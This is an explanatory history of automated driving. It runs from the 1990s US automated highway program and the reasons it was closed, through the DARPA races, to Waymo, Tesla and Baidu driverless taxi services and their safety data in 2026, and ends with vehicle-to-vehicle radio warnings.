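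The published results describe runs without faults. PATH had written software to handle failures, for example by widening the gaps between cars to as much as 15 metres if a radio stopped working. But if a brake or steering actuator failed, the car would alert the driver to take over. That is hard to reconcile with a design that excluded drivers from control because they react too slowly.

Vehicles from all the teams covered about 8,000 automated miles on the interstate, including rehearsals. Nobody crashed during the demonstration, but human drivers typically go much further than 8,000 miles between crashes, so the distance was far too short to show that automation was safer.

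### The cars that did not need the magnets

Carnegie Mellon, which had been building camera-guided research cars since the 1980s, brought two sedans, a minivan and two city buses. The sedans and buses, which the university called free agents, were fully automated and self-contained, and could find the lane without magnets.

A camera behind the windshield filmed the road, and software called RALPH converted the picture into a view from above. It then searched for the curve that best matched all the visible lines. These could include pavement joints and the edge of the shoulder as well as lane markings, so the software suited California, where many lanes had raised dots instead of painted stripes. Radar detected vehicles ahead and to the sides, and a laser scanner covered the rear.

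During the demonstration, one sedan changed lanes to let the faster minivan pass and later steered around a plastic barrel. It radioed the barrel's position to the vehicles behind, which changed lanes before their own sensors had detected the barrel. Each vehicle could also drive without the radio.

Thorpe and colleagues compared the two designs point by point:

| | PATH's platoon | Carnegie Mellon's free agents |
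|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Keep them off the lane | Detect and avoid them |
| Driver | No control until the car has left the lane | Can take over at any time, as with cruise control |
| Grouping | Platoons | Mostly single cars |
| Lanes | Dedicated | Shared with human drivers |
| Introduction | Revolutionary | Gradual, one vehicle at a time |

The free agents offered little relief from congestion. They followed 1.5 seconds apart, which is 45 metres at 30 metres per second. By the same formula, a lane of such cars would carry about 2,200 vehicles an hour, the figure the consortium assumed for human drivers. The free agents were meant to improve safety, a choice Thorpe and colleagues connect to geography. Berkeley is in a congested region with wide freeways, whereas western Pennsylvania has few crowded expressways. Only about 100,000 of the roughly 4 million miles of road in the United States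 had limited access, so equipping the road could not prevent most accidents.

Carnegie Mellon's runs were also staged. The cars simulated a speed command from a nonexistent traffic centre, and the team had positioned the vehicles to leave room for each lane change. When a sedan had to stop for a blocked lane, the traffic that kept it from changing lanes was simulated too. The "mixed traffic" consisted of the team's own vehicles with drivers who knew the plan, so the runs could not show how free agents would handle drivers from outside the team. Rillings said afterwards that cameras were not yet as reliable as magnets.

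Other teams combined the approaches. Honda's cars used cameras and radar for rural roads and magnets for cities. Ohio State University laid a strip of foil-lined tape that reflected radar, so one sensor could detect both the lane and the car ahead. Toyota began with driver warnings and added functions until two cars drove themselves.

Thorpe and colleagues thought free agents could come first and platoons later. Free-agent technology would start as warnings and assistance for drivers, and agencies would dedicate lanes to platoons once enough people owned automated cars. This would ease the two-sided adoption problem, since free agents were useful on their own. But a free agent controlled the throttle through its ordinary cruise control, while a platoon needed faster, more precise control and constant radio contact. Owners would have had to buy more equipment before a dedicated lane could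 deliver the throughput that justified it.

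## Why the US program was closed, 1996 to 1998

The Department of Transportation turned away from automated highways several months before the San Diego demonstration. According to the Transportation Research Board committee, officials began to question in late 1996 whether the program should or could specify a fully automated system so early. The officials gave a slightly later date, January 1997, to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Surface Transportation* (1997), a letter of 9 June to the chairwoman of a House subcommittee on technology, sets out the reasons they gave that spring.

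The 1991 act was due to expire in late 1997, and its renewal gave the administration and Congress a chance to review the department's spending. Those running the program, including its federal manager, Richard (Dick) Bishop, still sounded confident. In February, Bishop and Lay (1997) wrote in *Where the Rubber Consorts with the Road* that "the consortium approach is working", despite unstable funding.

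That spring the department told the consortium that it planned to put less emphasis on choosing an automated highway system and more on technology that could soon help drivers avoid crashes. The administration's bill to renew the 1991 act did not explicitly provide for the consortium. According to GAO, the bill would also have limited the federal share of long-range research with private partners to 50 percent, down from the consortium's 80 percent. Members would have had to contribute about $14 million a year instead of about $6 million, based on the consortium's planned budget of $202 million over seven years. The consortium polled its members and concluded that it would probably fold if the limit applied to it.

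The consortium was busy preparing the demonstration and responded slowly. By the summer it had postponed choosing a system and was looking for early uses of automation, such as snowplows, convoys of trucks led by one driver, and buses that steered themselves around a maintenance yard. In most of these, one operator would buy all the vehicles, so nobody would have to wait for the public to buy automated cars.

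The August demonstration did not change the department's mind, although *Demo '97 A Glimpse Into the Future*, an article in the Federal Highway Administration's newsletter, still called the program the agency's largest single research project. In December 1997 the department told the consortium that it would withdraw all financial support as of 30 September 1998, citing changed priorities and a tight budget. The 1991 act had expired and Congress had extended it only temporarily, which left research funds short. That extension was still in force when the department announced the withdrawal, although Cheon places the withdrawal after Congress had passed the act's successor.

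The change of direction came before the demonstration, so a poor demonstration could not have caused it. The shortage of funds in late 1997 also came too late to explain it. The committee wrote that the shortage "hastened" a decision driven by the department's new priorities.

### What the program cost

The 1991 act authorised $650 million over six years for the whole field of intelligent transportation, including traffic management, traveller information and route guidance. The department budgeted about a tenth of its research and development money in this field for automated highways, but Novak (2013), in the Smithsonian Magazine article *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was*, wrote that the full $650 million was to develop technology for driverless cars on an automated highway.

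A table that GAO enclosed with its letter gives the sums committed, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Federal government | Consortium members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 (early studies) | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 1995 | 19.2 | 2.5 | 21.7 |
| 1996 | 16.5 | 8.2 | 24.7 |
| 1997 (planned) | 22.0 | 8.5 | 30.5 |
| Total | 71.8 | 19.2 | 91.0 |

The federal total of $71.8 million is about 11 percent of $650 million. Of that total, $14.1 million went to studies done before the consortium existed, which left the consortium $57.7 million, or about $19 million a year. According to the committee, the department had planned to provide an average of about $20 million a year, while an 80 percent share of the $202 million budget would have been about $23 million a year. The consortium received less than either figure, and the committee reports shortfalls in two of the three years.

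Actual spending was lower still. By the end of fiscal year 1996, the federal government had spent $42.3 million, including money for the early studies. The table stops a year before federal support ended, so it does not show the program's final cost.

### Early optimism and later objections

Before creating the consortium, the department paid teams from universities and industry to spend a year looking for obstacles to automated highways. Six teams examined institutional and social questions. According to the summary of their findings, there appeared to be "no insurmountable institutional or societal barriers". The department took this as grounds to go ahead.

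The same studies contained many warnings. The teams expected that adding roads in cities would be difficult, that highway agencies would need more staff and technical skill, and that people would complain about fairness if lanes were reserved for owners of expensive cars. Their estimates of the reduction in crashes from automating urban interstates ranged from 26 to 85 percent, which was too wide a range to be much use in planning. They also thought full automation would probably arrive gradually, beginning with collision warnings.

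A finding that no barrier is insurmountable is little guide to how long they will take to overcome. The Transportation Research Board committee thought the department had paid too little attention at this stage to whether anyone could specify a preferred system in less than a decade. Several organisations that carried out the studies later joined the consortium, so they stood to gain if the work continued.

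The objections became clearer when the consortium consulted those who would have to build, pay for or live with the system. State and local officials worried about the expense and the politics of reserving lanes for automated cars. An official of the national association of state highway agencies told GAO that most agencies cared about immediate maintenance and safety problems and did not plan far enough ahead to support full automation. Others told GAO that money was scarce even for maintaining ordinary highways.

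Planners and environmentalists were concerned about the extra traffic. A study for the consortium estimated that platoons would reduce fuel use by up to 25 percent per vehicle mile, but the consortium did not report what would happen to total fuel use. If a lane carried twice as many cars and each used a quarter less fuel, the lane's fuel consumption would rise by half. Some of those cars would have come from other roads, so any national increase would be smaller, but the saving per car did not show whether total fuel use would fall.

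Carmakers, their suppliers and insurers doubted that anyone had studied liability thoroughly enough to justify optimism about rapid deployment.

The safety case was also weaker than it looked. Urban interstates, the most likely place for an automated highway, carried nearly 15 percent of the country's motor traffic but had only 5 percent of its fatal crashes. The most optimistic early estimate was that automation could prevent 85 percent of crashes of all kinds. If it had prevented that share of fatal crashes on urban interstates, fatal crashes nationwide would have fallen by about 4 percent. This helps explain why the department looked elsewhere as it gave safety a higher priority.

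At a workshop in Minneapolis in September 1996, the consortium asked participants to help narrow down the possible designs. The participants preferred to discuss whether automated highways were worth having, and were more interested in partial automation than in the plan for full automation. Within a few months, the department began to have doubts of its own.

Most of these objections outlasted the program. In 2007 Ferlis listed dedicated lanes, liability, cost and environmental effects among seven remaining challenges. He added the growth of truck traffic, which the consortium had left out of its throughput models. A typical stretch of urban interstate carried more than 9,300 freight trucks a day, and he expected more than 21,000 by 2035. He also expected the two-sided adoption problem to leave new automated lanes underused for some time.

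### The 1998 review's reasons

The Transportation Research Board committee found that "daunting technical, social, and institutional issues" stood between the San Diego demonstration and a working system in any city. It gave three reasons for agreeing with the department's decision to stop.

The committee did not believe that the consortium could develop, evaluate and select a preferred system in seven years. Selecting one meant weighing safety against throughput, and public spending against the cost to motorists. The committee noted that people usually settle such questions through markets and politics, which take time. It added that even the interstate highways, often described as revolutionary, followed years of experience with toll roads and parkways. That experience let the federal government and the states agree on specifications, but nobody had comparable experience of running an automated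 lane.

The 1997 deadline for a demonstration added to the difficulty. The demonstration took about 15 percent of the consortium's spending over three years, while federal money was falling short, and the committee considered it "largely ancillary" to choosing a system.

The department told the consortium both to assess automated highways objectively and to build public support for them. The committee found that the consortium's reports tended to emphasise results that favoured early deployment. After a two-day workshop on land use, for example, the consortium reported that the experts had concluded automated highways would have "minimal impact", but the workshop's draft report contained no such conclusion. The consortium also claimed that liability, environmental and infrastructure issues would resemble those of ordinary highways, which the committee called "highly conjectural". The committee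 documented its criticism of the reports better than its other criticisms, because it compared the consortium's conclusions with the consortium's own records.

The department had a similar conflict because it sponsored the program and belonged to the consortium it oversaw. No outside body reviewed the work until the department was already changing course. By contrast, a National Research Council committee had done three reviews since 1993 of the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles, a federal project with carmakers to develop more efficient cars. The Transportation Research Board committee thought an outside review might have drawn attention to the lack of research on drivers. The department had commissioned a three-year study of how people would use automated highways, but the contractor, Honeywell, did most of the work before the consortium began. The designs then changed, and the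 consortium did little further research on drivers.

A management committee made most of the major decisions about direction and funding by consensus. It had a manager from each of the nine core members, nine representatives chosen by the associates, and one from the department. The core members' places were fixed, and their budgets were allocated in advance.

This arrangement made it hard to respond when the department changed its priorities. As GAO observed, vehicle-centred research might suit General Motors and Delco but hold little interest for Bechtel, Parsons Brinckerhoff and Caltrans, whose work was in roads. To change plans quickly, some members would have had to vote to end their own part in the program.

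The committee gave the most weight to the deadline. It suspected that no reorganisation of the consortium would have made the mission achievable. On that view, the conflicting roles and the need for consensus made the consortium slow to recognise the problem and adapt, but better management would not have produced a national specification by 2002.

### The review as evidence

The Federal Highway Administration paid for the review, and the department set its four questions: whether the program still merited major investment, what its successor should keep, how well the consortium had worked, and whether the consortium should have a role in the successor. GAO dates the request to April 1997. *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*, by Menzies, who directed the study, dates it to June. April is more likely, because GAO's letter of 9 June already mentions the request. In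 either case, the department had begun to change direction before it requested the review.

The committee first met at the San Diego demonstration and held two more meetings that autumn. The department announced the end of funding before the committee had finished, so the review cannot have caused the closure. The committee was in the awkward position of assessing a decision its sponsor had already made.

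The committee did not assess the technology either. It called its work a program review "rather than a critique of specific technologies" and said the hurried schedule had ruled out a fuller evaluation. It also complained that the consortium had not produced objective summaries of its findings. Menzies adds that the committee did not critically examine the department's plans for the future. The committee's support for the closure is evidence that the program was unlikely to meet its goal on time, but not that platoons would have failed or that the successor program was a better use of the money.

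In the review's favour, the committee criticised its sponsor, the department, for imposing the consensus rule, combining promotion with evaluation and failing to provide steady funding. It also asked for more than the department was offering, including an independent evaluation of the consortium's technical work and continued research on communication between vehicles and between vehicles and the road.

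### Budget pressure and the case for continuing

Officials in the department's office for intelligent transportation gave GAO two reasons for the change. Research that would produce no benefits for 20 to 30 years had "virtually no support within the administration," and the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, was particularly unsympathetic. The consortium's consultations had also found limited support among state agencies, local planners and environmental groups.

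GAO was independent of the department, but its explanation came from the officials who had made the change, and they had an interest in presenting it as forced on them. GAO's account is still valuable because it predates both the demonstration and the review. GAO also identified a drawback that the officials did not dispute. Automated highways had been the main long-term project in the department's intelligent transportation research, and transportation experts had already told GAO in 1996 that the department did too little long-term work.

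Bishop's recollection is similar. In *Richard Bishop on the path to autonomous driving*, a late 2020 interview with Intertraffic, he said that political pressure over budgets had left a "long-term oriented, futuristic research program" unable to withstand scrutiny. He was speaking more than twenty years later about a program he had run, and he did not mention state officials' objections. He also recalled that the program began with a two-line clause that someone on a congressional committee had inserted. If so, it may have had few committed defenders in Congress when its budget came under review.

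The program's cost was small compared with the $1.3 billion that intelligent transportation had received by 1997, so the long wait for benefits probably mattered more than the cost. Government Technology's report on the demonstration gave 2020 as the target for public use, 23 years away. Weak support among the states would have made such a wait harder to defend to the budget office, so the committee's explanation and Bishop's are compatible.

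Steven Shladover, an engineer at Berkeley's PATH program, argued for continuing the work in his 1998 paper *Why We Should Develop a Truly Automated Highway System*. In Cheon's summary, he said an automated highway could restore free-flowing speeds on congested urban roads, allow faster travel between cities and free drivers' time for other things. PATH had been a core member of the consortium, so Shladover was defending his own field. But he correctly saw that the department was giving something up, because a collision warning may prevent a crash, but it leaves the driver driving and does not let cars travel in platoons.

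These benefits left open how a state could justify the first lane. Shladover addressed this in *Progressive Deployment Steps Leading Toward an Automated Highway System* (2000). His sequence began with adaptive cruise control, then added communication between vehicles and protected lanes, with separate plans for buses, heavy trucks and cars. By then he and the department agreed on where to start but differed on whether the steps should lead to a dedicated lane.

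### The Intelligent Vehicle Initiative

The successor program, the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, built on crash-avoidance research that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was already doing. GAO described three levels of technology:

1. Warnings when a driver comes too close to another vehicle or begins to leave the road.
2. Warnings in more complicated situations, such as intersections, together with drowsiness monitoring, better vision at night and in fog, and temporary control of the car if the driver ignores a warning.
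3. More advanced collision avoidance, including control of steering, acceleration and braking.

The department expected prototype vehicles with several of these functions in six to eight years, and expected the third level to take much longer. Before the field tests, the safety agency estimated that driver assistance could prevent about 1 million of the 6.4 million crashes on American roads each year. That estimate depended on drivers being able to use the warnings without being distracted by them, which the agency had not yet established.

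The initiative avoided most of the objections that state officials had raised. A collision warning system is useful on its own, so a carmaker could sell it one vehicle at a time without waiting for a highway agency. The department planned to work mainly with the car industry, first encouraging it to equip a small number of cars. In exchange, the department gave up the large increase in throughput that had justified the automated highway.

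The director of the department's intelligent transportation office told GAO that the department was not abandoning full automation and regarded the new technologies as "stepping stones" towards it. Some work on communication between cars and the road continued. In June 2003, according to Ferlis, the initiative demonstrated a system in which a traffic signal communicated with an approaching car to warn a driver about to run a red light.

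But the department did not return to a national automated highway program. In the foreword to the Federal Highway Administration's *Recent International Activity in Cooperative Vehicle–Highway Automation Systems* (2012), two of the agency's directors wrote that American interest in the subject had been "at a relatively low level in recent years". They called for a fresh look at vehicle automation because carmakers and information technology companies were becoming interested in it.

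## How self-contained vehicles took over, 1986 to 2026

The cars that Carnegie Mellon drove in San Diego without magnets came out of more than ten years of work on computer vision. The leading groups, in Munich and Pittsburgh, could test on ordinary roads without waiting for a highway agency to install anything.

### Cameras on ordinary roads

Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the Bundeswehr University Munich, fitted a five-tonne Mercedes van with cameras and computers, and by 1986 it was driving itself. The following year it reached 96 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. The computers of the time could not analyse a whole video image quickly enough to steer by it, so Dickmanns had the van's computer search only small parts of each image. The computer kept a running estimate of the road's curve and the van's position in the lane, and used it to predict where the lane's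 edges should appear in the next image. It then searched small windows around those places and corrected the estimate by any difference between the predicted and actual edges.

Europe's Prometheus project paid for larger tests. In 1994 two Mercedes saloons covered more than 1,000 kilometres in normal traffic on motorways near Paris. In 1995 one of them drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back, with the computer in control for about 95 percent of the distance. On average a person had to intervene every 9 kilometres.

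Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project built its first van in 1986, with money from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Dean Pomerleau's 1989 program ALVINN was a small neural network trained to steer using examples of human driving. In 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98 percent. They worked the accelerator and brakes.

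While the consortium was still comparing designs, these trips showed that a car could find its lane on unmodified roads. The trips were far from driverless, because someone had to be ready to take over within seconds. A platoon on a fenced lane with magnets looked closer to working without a driver.

### DARPA's races

The US military had little use for a prepared road because it wanted vehicles that could carry supplies through places where it did not control the highways and an enemy could destroy anything it installed. In a defence act for 2001, Congress set a goal for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA, which had funded research on such vehicles since the 1980s, then offered a prize.

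| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon, 7.4 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, one of them over the ten-hour limit | Stanford, 6 hours 54 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon, 4 hours 10 minutes |

Nobody collected the $1 million on offer in 2004. Stanford won $2 million in 2005, and Carnegie Mellon won the same amount in 2007.

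The prize removed several difficulties that had slowed the consortium. DARPA specified a result and left the design to each team, so nobody had to persuade eight other members to agree on a design. Failed teams cost the agency little, and a team could change its approach between races without renegotiating anyone's budget. All but one of the 2005 finalists went further than the best car of 2004.

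But the prize did not pay for everything. Carnegie Mellon had two decades of federally funded research behind it, universities and sponsors covered much of the teams' costs, and in 2007 DARPA gave some teams development contracts of up to $1 million each. A prize suited this problem because one vehicle could succeed by itself, whereas a team competing to build the best automated highway would have needed a highway agency as a partner.

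The courses were easier than public roads. In the desert, DARPA gave each team a file of closely spaced GPS coordinates two hours before the start and kept the robots apart. The 2007 race added junctions, parking and other moving cars, but it had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and DARPA gave the teams a digital map of the streets.

### Lasers, maps and learned software

The races brought together the techniques that driverless taxis later used. The most visible was lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse returns from an object 30 metres away after 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. In the 1950s, O'Maha had found that instruments were poor at this kind of short-range measurement. Five of the six cars that finished in 2007 carried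 a spinning unit with 64 lasers, which built a three-dimensional picture of the car's surroundings.

Stanford's 2005 winner also used machine learning to see beyond the range of its lasers. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the lasers first identified a patch of safe ground just ahead. The computer learned what that patch looked like to the camera, then searched the rest of the image for similar ground further off. It did this continuously, so the car adjusted as the surface and light changed. In later city cars, neural networks trained on many recorded examples took on harder tasks, such as recognising cyclists and predicting where they would go.

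Detailed maps replaced some of the functions of PATH's magnets. A survey car records the lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights in advance. A driverless car then matches its laser readings against the map to find its position to within centimetres, while ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by metres. The car also uses the map to work out where to look for each traffic light. A company can make a map by driving down the street and can correct it without asking the street's owner, whereas a highway agency had to bury PATH's magnets.

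### One company and one city at a time

Google began its self-driving project in January 2009 and hired leading engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. The company's founders set a first target of driving ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over, and the team met it the next year. According to court filings in a later lawsuit, Google spent $1.1 billion on the project from 2009 to 2015. That was about 15 times what the federal government had committed to automated highways by 1997, or about ten times after adjusting for inflation.

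Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in December 2016. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, more than 11 years after the project began, which is longer than the consortium was planned to last. Automation was still slow with a self-contained design, but the design allowed one wealthy company to keep paying for the work without first showing a budget office or a state legislature that the benefits were near.

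Operating as a taxi company also made Waymo's early cars useful. Waymo owned the vehicles, so it did not have to persuade private buyers to pay for lidar, and it could spread the cost over many trips. It could restrict the cars to streets it had mapped and tested. A rider needed only a phone, and the value of the first ride in Phoenix did not depend on how many other self-driving cars were on the road.

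Waymo repeats the same steps in each new city. In Munich, where it plans to start in 2027, it was to begin by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It usually offers driverless rides to employees next, then to invited customers, then to everyone. In Houston and Dallas, it opened its service to invited riders in February 2026 and to everyone in August. A problem in one city need not stop service in the others, and Waymo can also withdraw from one kind of road. In 2026 it halted freeway trips for more than two months while its cars kept using other streets. Automated highway programs had started with freeways because they have no crossings or pedestrians, but Waymo did not offer freeway trips to the public until late 2025, five years after its first driverless service.

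Waymo grew slowly at first and then quickly. Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million miles without a human driver, a distance its fleet now covers in about two days. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. They had passed 400,000 by February 2026, when the company raised $16 billion.

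The business still loses money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division has other businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's, but it is more than 20 times what the government and the consortium together had committed to the automated highway by 1997. In October Waymo took out its first loan, of $5 billion. Lenders charged for the risk, with an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Dina (2026) in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. Dimauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that some of the money will go towards increasing the fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027.

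Waymo outlasted several competitors. General Motors, which had led the consortium, bought the driverless-car company Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. It gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024, a little over a year after a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Private owners can lose patience, as the Department of Transportation did, but several companies were working separately, so the others could continue when one stopped.

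### The services in late 2026

The operators publish different measures for different dates, and the Chinese figures below are about a year older than the American ones.

| Operator | Cities | Recent activity | Total driverless distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 in the US | 3.9 million miles a week (average, April to June 2026) | 271 million miles (June 2026) |
| Tesla | 8 in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area with supervising drivers | 558,000 miles in its best week (to mid-October 2026) | 10 million miles, possibly including supervised driving (December 2026) |
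| Baidu Apollo Go | 22, mostly in China (October 2025) | 250,000 rides in its best week (October 2025) | About 87 million miles (October 2025) |

Waymo's largest market is California, where it must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo provided 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter of 2026, according to commission data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). September set a record of about 357,000 rides a week, only 8 percent above April's peak.

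Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet there appeared to be running without supervisors by August 2026. Tesla uses cameras without lidar, which makes its cars cheaper to equip. In one week of October, it drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, declared that the race "was never a real contest". *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that he was comparing Tesla's best week with a months-old average, and that Waymo drives about seven times as far nationally. In December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles in total, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) found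 it unclear whether this included supervised trips.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025. That is about 240,000 a week, close to Waymo's rate in spring 2025. Its smaller rival Pony.ai had almost 1,000 driverless taxis in November 2025 and planned to have 3,000 by the end of 2026.

Driverless taxis are an ordinary paid service in some cities, but they make up a small part of all driving. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. At its spring 2026 rate, Waymo would account for about 200 million of those miles.

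### The safety comparison

Waymo's record, unlike the consortium's, is long enough to show a good deal about crash rates. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

The comparison has four steps:

1. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, which cover any crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag.
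2. It takes human crash rates from police reports and traffic counts for the same cities, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
3. It adjusts the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
4. For injury crashes of any severity, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent that never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably favours the human drivers.

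Through June 2026, over 271 million miles, the results were:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |

The safety gain varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. A car can avoid running a red light but has less control over whether the driver behind hits it. These counts are calculated from the published differences and percentages.

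Waymo staff did most of this research, but outsiders can check part of it because the federal crash reports are public. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier, peer-reviewed version in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered about 56 million miles and found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which depend on fault, and also found large reductions over 25 million miles.

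The evidence for fewer injuries is strong, but it has three limits. The serious-injury figure depends on about three crashes, and Waymo leaves a crash out of that category until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise. The benchmark is an average that includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. The comparison also covers mapped city streets, so it provides little evidence about safety on freeways, the roads for which engineers designed the automated highway.

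Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to travel without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*). Setting that to 5 percent gives *rm* ≈ 3, or *m* ≈ 275 million miles. Waymo has now driven about that far, but its cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by early 2025. In both, another road user ran into the Waymo car, but the calculation requires that there be no deaths, regardless of who was to blame.

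Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Dina reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars act around school buses. For Tesla, it is too early to compare even serious-injury crashes, because at Waymo's benchmark rate human drivers would have only about two in 10 million miles.

### How self-contained the cars are

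A driverless taxi steers and brakes with its own sensors and computers, but the service depends on much outside the car. Waymo's cars work only where the company has made a map, and Quartz (2026) notes that this also limits what the safety data cover. The cars need readable lane markings, working traffic lights, and a mobile network to receive bookings and contact staff. The company also needs a permit in some states. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, attributes Tesla's concentration in Texas and Florida to those states' lighter rules.

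Remote staff are the least visible part. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, it can send a question to a person, who answers or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about 73 an hour across the state.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut off power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars first sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that they formed a backlog, and waiting cars blocked traffic at junctions. Waymo suspended the service that evening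 and resumed it the next day. It then changed the software to account for regional power cuts, so that cars would proceed with fewer checks.

A backlog can form quickly because the normal rate of requests is low. If 500 cars each sent one request within the same 15 minutes, the rate would be 2,000 an hour, about 27 times the average for the whole of California in 2026. Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day would be inadequate, even if every car could have handled its own junction after a short delay. Relying on a shared help desk removes some of the protection against widespread faults that Varaiya had expected from putting the computing in the car.

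The taxis still rely on infrastructure, but unlike the automated highway, they don't need other organizations to build it for them. Waymo makes its own maps and employs its own staff. Cities and phone companies had already installed traffic lights and mobile networks for other users, and would maintain them without driverless cars. The taxis are therefore "self-contained" in the sense that no one else has to invest in infrastructure for them, although they can't operate alone.

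### The capacity that independent cars give up

Self-contained cars have not delivered the increase in throughput that justified the automated highway. Shladover, Su and Lu simulated a freeway lane in *Impacts of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Freeway Traffic Flow* (2012), using the gaps that drivers had chosen in road tests. Cars that measured the gap with their own sensors hardly changed the lane's capacity, because drivers set about the same gap they would have kept themselves. When every car also received radio messages from the one ahead, capacity rose from about 2,000 vehicles an hour to about 4,000. This is much less than the consortium's highest estimates for platoons, but it did not require 2-metre gaps.

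Independent cars can also make traffic less stable. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020) tested the adaptive cruise control of seven cars on sale in the United States, and none had string stability, so small slowdowns would grow along a line of them. Not every car without a radio has this fault. In an experiment by Stern and colleagues (2018), about 20 people drove around a circular track until stop-and-go waves formed. A single automated car among them then smoothed the waves by holding a steady speed. Better software could therefore recover some lost capacity without cooperation between cars.

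A taxi service adds empty miles, which the consortium's models did not include. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter, so each mile with a passenger involved about 1.9 miles of driving. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that cars were preparing for new areas, so the share could fall again. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, but people driving their own cars to work do not. If driverless taxis replaced those commutes with the same share of empty miles, a road would need nearly twice the throughput to carry the same number of people.

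## The second attempt at cooperation: radio links between cars and roads, 1999 to 2026

After the automated highway program ended, cooperation between vehicles continued in a simpler form. Cars would broadcast their position and speed by radio and use the messages they received to warn their drivers of likely crashes. The federal government reserved a radio band for this purpose in 1999 and proposed in 2017 to require the radios in all new cars. It withdrew the proposal in 2023.

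The radio effort helps to separate the possible causes of the earlier failure because it faced fewer obstacles. Cars with radios could use ordinary lanes, so no state had to build or convert any, and drivers kept control instead of trusting a machine to steer at close range. If dedicated lanes and full automation had been the main obstacles, the radios should have spread much more easily. But as with a platoon, a driver gained little from the equipment unless other drivers had it too.

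### How cars warn one another

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), the proposal to require the radios, describes the system in detail. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for new cars, and V2V means vehicle-to-vehicle.) A warning takes four steps:

1. A car finds its position by satellite and reads its speed, heading and brake status from its own systems.
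2. It broadcasts these in a standard format, the "basic safety message", about ten times a second. Cars up to about 300 metres away in any direction can receive it.
3. A receiving car checks the message's digital signature to confirm that it came from a certified device and that nobody has altered it.
4. The receiving car's computer compares the sender's predicted path with its own and warns the driver if the two are likely to collide.

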